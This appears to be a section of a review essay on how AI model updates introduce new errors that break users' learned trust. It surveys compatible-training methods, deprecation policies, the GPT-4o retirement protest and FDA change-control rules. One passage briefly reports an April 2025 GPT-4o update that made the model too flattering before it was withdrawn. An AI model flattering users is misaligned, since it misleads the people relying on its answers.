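For every 100 rounds played with the old beliefs, a player earns $2.00 more with the more compatible update than with the more accurate one. After relearning the boundary, the player earns 8 cents less per 100 rounds with the compatible update, so the more accurate one would need 2,500 rounds to make up the $2.00. A developer who expects users to adapt quickly and keep the model for years should prefer the more accurate update. If updates are frequent, the next one may arrive before users have made up the difference.

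### Copying the old model's scores

Yan and colleagues use the term *positive-congruent training* for training that reduces both total errors and new errors. They tested the same extra weighting as Bansal and colleagues, with λ = 1, on image-recognition networks. The weighting lowered the new-error rate only from 6.4% to 5.7% when they retrained ResNet-18. On photographs of plants and animals, it raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a weight that is large enough to help but doesn't make the network memorise the examples given extra weight.

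They had more success with *focal distillation*. Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, which here are the raw scores a network gives each category before it turns them into probabilities. Focal distillation adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

(α + β) × ½ × (distance between the two networks' scores)² if the old network was right

α × ½ × (distance between the two networks' scores)² if it was wrong

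The best setting was α = 1 and β = 5, which makes the new network copy the old one six times as strongly where the old one was right as where it was wrong. This setting produced new errors on 2.4% of photographs, compared with 3.9% when the new network copied all answers equally and 5.3% when it copied only the right ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that a new network has to see how the old one behaves on every kind of case to reproduce its successes.

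The table gives the new-error rate for each method, with the new network's total error rate in brackets. In the last column, the old network was trained on half as much data.

| | ResNet-18, retrained | ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.4% (30.3%) | 4.9% (25.9%) | 3.6% (23.8%) |
| Extra weight on old successes | 5.7% (29.3%) | 3.8% (24.4%) | 3.1% (23.3%) |
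| Focal distillation | 2.4% (30.5%) | 2.9% (26.5%) | 2.4% (27.9%) |
| Ensembles | 1.7% (26.0%) | 1.6% (22.2%) | 2.7% (22.0%) |

These results seem to contradict those of Bansal and colleagues, who found that copying worked less well than extra weight. The quality of the old model probably explains much of the difference. In the first column, the old network was as good as the new one, and copying it barely changed the total number of errors. In the last column, the old network was much weaker, and focal distillation prevented about 11 new errors per 1,000 photographs but left the new network with 41 more errors in total. Bansal and colleagues' old classifiers had learned from only 200 cases, so theirs was an even harder test for copying.

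### Averaging out chance

The last row of the table uses *ensembles*, groups of networks that differ only in their random starting values. Yan and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 networks for the old model and 16 for the new one (fewer in the last column). Both new errors and total errors fell, even though no network copied another.

Ensembles help because many new errors come from chance in training. Suppose the correct category for a photograph scores an average of 2 points above its nearest rival across many training runs, with a standard deviation of 2. A single network will get the photograph wrong about 16% of the time, so replacing one network with another introduces a new error about 13% of the time. Averaging the scores of 16 independently trained networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, and the ensemble almost never gets this photograph wrong. Averaging helps less if the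 two categories are nearly tied.

Running 16 networks for every photograph takes too much computation for most products. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains eight networks, averages their scores, and teaches a single network to match the average on the ten highest-scoring categories. It then discards the eight. When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, this method reduced new errors from 4.3% to 2.1%, and the new network's total errors from 24.7% to 23.1%. With a BERT model that sorts news articles, new errors fell from 0.93% to 0.29% and accuracy barely changed.

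These figures apply when the developer has trained both the old and the new model this way. If the old model is already in use and was trained ordinarily, Zhao and colleagues penalize the new model for departing from the old one's scores, so it again copies the old model to some extent. Training each version also requires eight extra networks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a simpler way to get a single model by averaging the internal numbers of several new models. This reduced new errors as much as averaging their predictions.

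Updates that add categories cause a different problem, because the new categories compete with the old ones. A program that has just learned to recognise wolves may start to mislabel huskies. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and remove it afterwards. If "wolf" gets 2 extra points, the network has to score "husky" more than 2 points higher to get a husky right, and that lead remains when the bonus is gone. They also train the network to match the old model and a separately trained new model where each is correct, so that it still learns to recognise wolves.

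On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, this lowered new errors from 9.2% to 6.1% and left the total error rate at about 33%. In the same test, new errors were 7.6% with ELODI and 7.2% with extra weight on old successes, so the best method depends on the kind of update.

### Changing stored answers one at a time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still decide which of its answers to adopt. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, consider a large collection of items that already have labels, such as someone's tagged photographs. Nobody knows which labels are right. When a new model arrives, their method uses Bayes' rule to combine its answer with those of earlier models, according to how accurate each one is. It changes a label only if

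probability of the new label / probability of the stored label > cost of a new error / benefit of a fix

Suppose a photograph shows either a dog or a wolf. The old model (right 80% of the time) labelled it "dog", and the new model (right 90% of the time) labels it "wolf". If their mistakes are independent and both animals were equally likely beforehand, the odds that it is a wolf are (0.9/0.1)/(0.8/0.2), or 2.25 to 1, so switching to the new label would be right more often than not. But under CAJA's payoffs, a new error costs a trusting user 20 cents, while a fix earns 4 cents once the user has learned to accept the answer. Switching is worthwhile only if the odds exceed 5 to 1, so the label stays "dog".

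Träuble and colleagues applied 16 successive updates to 25,000 ImageNet photographs. A photograph could suffer more than one new error over the series.

| Rule for changing a label | New errors in total | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the newest model | 24,214 | 79.2% |
| Follow the majority of models so far | 7,352 | 78.9% |
| Require odds above 10 to 1 | 2,112 | 77.0% |

The majority rule removed 70% of the new errors and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the stricter rule removed 91% but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The method can also use less computing time by rechecking only the most doubtful labels. When it rechecked 10% of the photographs at each update, the stricter rule produced 515 new errors and a final accuracy of 75.2%.

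The calculation treats the models' mistakes as independent, so it overstates the evidence from several similar models. The method also suits photo collections better than hospitals. A new patient has no stored prediction, so the hospital would have to keep running the older models alongside the new one.

### Which new errors matter?

All these methods try to reduce new errors in general, but a new error does harm only if someone relies on the answer. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a skin-cancer program's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. For this doctor, the new errors on faces matter far more than any on backs or legs.

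Martinez and colleagues therefore give extra weight to cases from one user's history, to the cases in that history that the old model got right, or to both. They try eight combinations and keep the one that works best for that user on data set aside to test them. To compare methods, they plot accuracy against compatibility and measure the area under the curve. A larger area means that improving compatibility reduces accuracy less.

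In two sets of records from educational software, the area grew by 23% and 21% on average. It grew by 307% for one student but shrank by up to 12% for 6 of the 20 students listed. Personalisation helped less when each "user" was a group, such as people with the same family role in census records (13%) or defendants of the same race (5%).

The students in these records were answering questions while the model predicted whether they would get them right, so they weren't deciding whether to accept its advice. Such a history shows which cases a person encounters, but not which of the AI's answers they trust. A developer who logs when users accept and override answers could instead multiply the dissonance by the share of users who accept the AI's answer on that kind of case. That would be closer to local compatibility, but it would also preserve answers that people trust for bad reasons and give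 less protection to users with unusual habits.

Martinez and colleagues also assume that a user's future cases will resemble past ones. They shuffled each user's history before dividing it, so their tests don't show what happens when a person's work changes.

### Methods for language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to one task by training an *adapter*, a small set of additional numbers. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again, and new errors can appear even if the task and its training data stay the same. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, propose a further round of training for the new adapter. At each word or part of a word in the training text, the adapter copies one of two models:

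- If its own prediction is correct, it copies the probabilities of the ordinary updated model.
- If its own prediction is wrong, it copies those of the old model.

This rule worked better than copying the old model only where the old model was right, much as Yan and colleagues found with images.

| Update and task | New errors, ordinary → MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary → MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, choosing how a passage continues | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
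| Llama 1 to 2, everyday reasoning | 11.6% → 7.6% | 74.8% → 79.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, choosing how a passage continues | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school maths | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

The first row shows the 40% reduction in new errors that Echterhoff and colleagues highlight. Much of it comes from higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer that can be new. If the same share of errors had been on examples the old model got right, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered new errors from 10.3% to about 7.8%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter gains accuracy by combining the two models' knowledge, as an ensemble does. The adapter also gets more training than an ordinary update, which may account for part of the gain.

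In the last row, copying Phi 1 lowered accuracy by 3 points. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the maths problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. The method also can't handle updates that change how a model splits text into pieces, such as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that developers should also avoid replacing one wrong answer with another, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. Someone who knows that a model always confuses two drug names can quickly correct the error. MUSCLE reduced such changes for the Llama update but had little effect on them for the Phi updates.

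More recent proposals don't change how the updated model is trained. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that an update had broken a particular answer, so that software could send those questions back to the old model. The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same text helped more often. No sign worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. Their trial of sending questions back is only a proof of concept, and the method needs both models' internal probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

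Choosing the questions well matters because going back to an old model can cause more new errors than the update did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that, with the simpler prompt, the new-error rate was 6.7% for the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% for the move back.

*Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes restoring lost abilities by transplanting parts of a model's inner layers, without any retraining. This assumes that a model's performance on a given task depends mostly on a few of its layers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers a narrower kind of update, which teaches a model that answers questions about images to decline those it can't answer. The method uses separate test images to limit how many right answers the model may give up. Any right answer it loses becomes a refusal, which a user can see,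 rather than a mistake they might accept.

### Do users benefit?

The studies by Yan, Zhao, Träuble, Martinez, Echterhoff, Ricci and their colleagues measured models' answers, not the decisions of people using them. Bansal and colleagues tested compatible updates with people in CAJA, but they scripted the errors of a simulated AI, Marvin, instead of retraining a classifier with the dissonance penalty. Marvin's compatible update introduced no new errors, and its remaining errors followed a simple rule, so a partial reduction in new errors, such as from 4.3% to 2.1%, may help less than their result suggests.

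Users don't automatically get the full benefit of an update, even a perfectly compatible one. Suppose Marvin improves from 80 right answers per 100 objects to 95, with no new errors. A player who keeps overriding Marvin on the 20 objects it used to get wrong still earns $3.20, but would earn 60 cents more by accepting the 15 answers that are now right. CAJA players can discover the improvement by comparing Marvin's recommendations with the answers they compute, but users of other systems may never notice it.

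Users with less accurate beliefs can benefit from an update immediately. A player who accepts every answer gains 20 cents for each error the update fixes, without learning anything. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the players who gained from a compatible update may have noticed that some answers they used to override were now right, or they may still have been accepting wrong answers that the update corrected.

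## What can providers do when an update will break users' expectations?

Even with the training methods just described, few updates avoid every new error, so a provider often has to release a model that will sometimes fail where users trust it. Two of the 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) apply to this situation. Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", means limiting disruptive changes to the system's behaviour. Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes", means telling users when the system adds or updates a capability.

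Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. One participant said guideline 14 was hard to assess in a single session. The paper's examples for these two guidelines concern the interface, not where the AI makes mistakes. A music app refreshed one list of songs and left the list above it alone, and a navigation app announced new features in pop-ups. The study tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, not whether following them helps users.

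### Keeping the old version

What users have learned about a model still applies if they can keep using it. But Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. This would let it bring a model back, but until it does, users can't use the model. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use that model, and developers can request access, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for every future model.

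People who stay with an old model also keep its errors. In the earlier CAJA example, a player who knows exactly when Marvin fails gives up only 20 cents per 100 rounds by staying with the 80% accurate version instead of learning the 85% accurate one. If the new Marvin were right 98% of the time, staying would cost 72 cents, which is more than the player could lose by switching without adapting.

Developers who build products on a company's models have more control than people who use a chatbot. They can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, or a name that the company reassigns to newer models, such as chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company switched chat-latest to a new model on November 24, 2026, and will keep changing it regularly. In *Backward compatibility*, part of its developer reference, OpenAI recommends using fixed versions and testing applications,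 because the same instructions can work differently between versions.

OpenAI lists such differences among the changes it considers backward compatible. That makes sense for software, because a developer's program will still run, but the updated model may make many new errors.

A fixed version name protects users only until the company retires that version, and some versions never get one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its developer service in February 2026 without having offered a dated copy of that later GPT-4o. People who use a developer's product may not know which model it runs on, or that the developer has switched models. Results can also change under the same version name, as the unexplained jump in Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on eligibility rules suggests.

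### How much notice do companies give?

The table shows the minimum notice that OpenAI and Anthropic promised developers as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's list of retirements and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: November 10, 2026 to February 10, 2027 |
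| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, that date is November 9, 2027. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud service, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and promises a period when both the old model and its replacement are available.

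OpenAI and Microsoft both allow themselves to retire models on shorter notice, OpenAI for safety or compliance reasons and Microsoft for compliance or security problems. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice, not six, that they would lose access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and its deprecation list doesn't explain why. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

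These periods may be too short for users to learn a new error boundary from experience. If a new model is wrong 1% of the time, a user who asks it 20 questions a day and checks one answer in ten will find about one error in 60 days and about four in six months.

Developers can learn faster by testing. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date. If a developer has 500 past cases with known answers and the update introduces errors in 1.9% of them, the developer will find nine or ten new errors by comparing the outputs case by case.

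### Releasing an update in stages

A provider can give an update to some users before others. If it picks them at random, it can compare their results with those of people still using the old version, a comparison that Bansal and colleagues' update experiment lacked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in team accuracy from 95% to 94% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 8,000 independent decisions with known outcomes from each group. Early results might look worse than the long-run effect because users would still be adjusting. Meanwhile, the provider would have to run both versions, and two doctors on the same ward might get different advice about similar patients.

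If an update turns out badly, the provider can withdraw it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, as Wu recounts. But users notice flattery far more easily than scattered new errors.

While both models are running, the provider could also warn users when the models disagree. In the hospital example with independent errors, a doctor would have to review only 68 of every 1,000 patients to catch all 19 new errors. The warnings would miss cases that both models got wrong, but the doctor may already know about those.

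### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025) points out that OpenAI gave no notice and that old GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers only, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

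Some users had knowledge that helped them work and was no longer useful. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for practical purposes, and some of these users had learned its quirks and built ways of working around them. But about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or friend, and about 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence.

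Wu's larger collection, which runs to March 2026, shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and 22,879 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
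| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

None of these categories is specifically about knowing where GPT-4o goes wrong. The last one comes closest, but 63% of the posts in it also mentioned trust or the relationship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than as a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable.

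A few complaints did concern errors. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction and found that GPT-5 made things up about a story it had apparently not read. A technical fault may also have caused some early complaints. The software that chose which model should answer broke on launch day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a post Willison reproduced.

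The protest can't measure how much harm new errors caused, because people don't complain about wrong answers they haven't noticed. Those people also need a different remedy from people who miss the old model's manner. OpenAI responded by improving the personality of later models and adding controls for qualities such as warmth. These changes may satisfy users who found GPT-5 cold, but they don't help anyone know which of its answers to doubt. Users might even be less likely to notice that a new model fails on different questions if it sounds like the old one, although none of these studies tested that.

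Giving people a choice of model doesn't always let them keep the one they know. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected a particular one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved users' old conversations to newer models. It did the same with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

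### Telling users what changed

Companies already publish summaries of their updates. OpenAI's release notes, for example, cover a new setting for how long a model thinks and when older models will be retired. Users who rely on an AI's answers also need to know which kinds of answers they should no longer trust after an update.

After the worst update in the earlier CAJA example, a player with outdated beliefs earns 20 cents per 100 rounds. If the developer told them only that Marvin was now 85% accurate and that its old weak spots no longer applied, they could accept every answer and earn $1.00. If the developer also told them exactly where Marvin now failed, they could earn $3.40.

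Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their tests after an update and give users revised behavior descriptions. They didn't test this, since the AI in their experiment never changed. None of the update experiments described earlier compared people who received a summary of the changes with people who didn't. Announcing an update without saying what changed could even make users less careful if, as Wang and Yin suggest, people expect updates to be improvements.

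Even a good summary can cover only errors that follow a pattern. When the new errors are scattered, the only useful advice for users may be to check more answers for a while. A short list of new weaknesses could also mislead users about whatever it leaves out. The lessons that Stringham and colleagues tested misled people in this way about questions on moral scenarios.

Retraining users would give them practice as well as information, but it takes effort every time the model changes. In an article for Microsoft, Bansal's team lists less retraining as one benefit of a compatible update. They write that if compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, users will need efficient explanations of how the model has changed.

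Teaching users about each update could take a lot of work, because someone has to find the new model's weak spots, write lessons about them and persuade people to take part. If a hospital gave 300 doctors a 20-minute lesson, each update would take 100 hours of their time. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and left ChatGPT the following March, so at that pace the hospital would have to repeat the lesson about three times a year. A company with millions of customers can't make them attend. The onboarding experiments described earlier also taught people about only one version of an AI, so they don't show how well a lesson can replace a belief that was correct before an update.

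### Rules for medical devices

Updates to medical software are subject to more outside control. In the United States, manufacturers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a device. For AI devices, they can ask for this in advance with a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts:

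- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding but recommends that manufacturers define in advance the results an updated device must achieve. According to FDA Law Blog (2025), under the December 2024 version, plans should cover how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the model, evaluates its performance and carries out updates, as well as training for end users.

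Manufacturers should tell users in a device's labelling that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Manufacturers should also record in the labelling when and how they made each change and how they informed users, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

The FDA's summary doesn't list an update's effect on clinicians' expectations among the things a manufacturer should assess. An update could therefore meet every accuracy target and still mislead the people using it, as the updates to the hospital classifier and the tuberculosis program CAD4TB could have.

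A manufacturer could address part of this problem within the existing structure by adding a maximum rate of new errors to its targets, both overall and for important groups of patients. It would also need a limit for a series of updates, since five updates that each introduced errors in 1% of cases could together affect up to 5%. That limit could go in the impact assessment, which, according to the legal site Mondaq, should already consider changes together as well as individually under the guidance. To find out whether clinicians had adjusted, though, the manufacturer would have to measure their decisions before and after the update.
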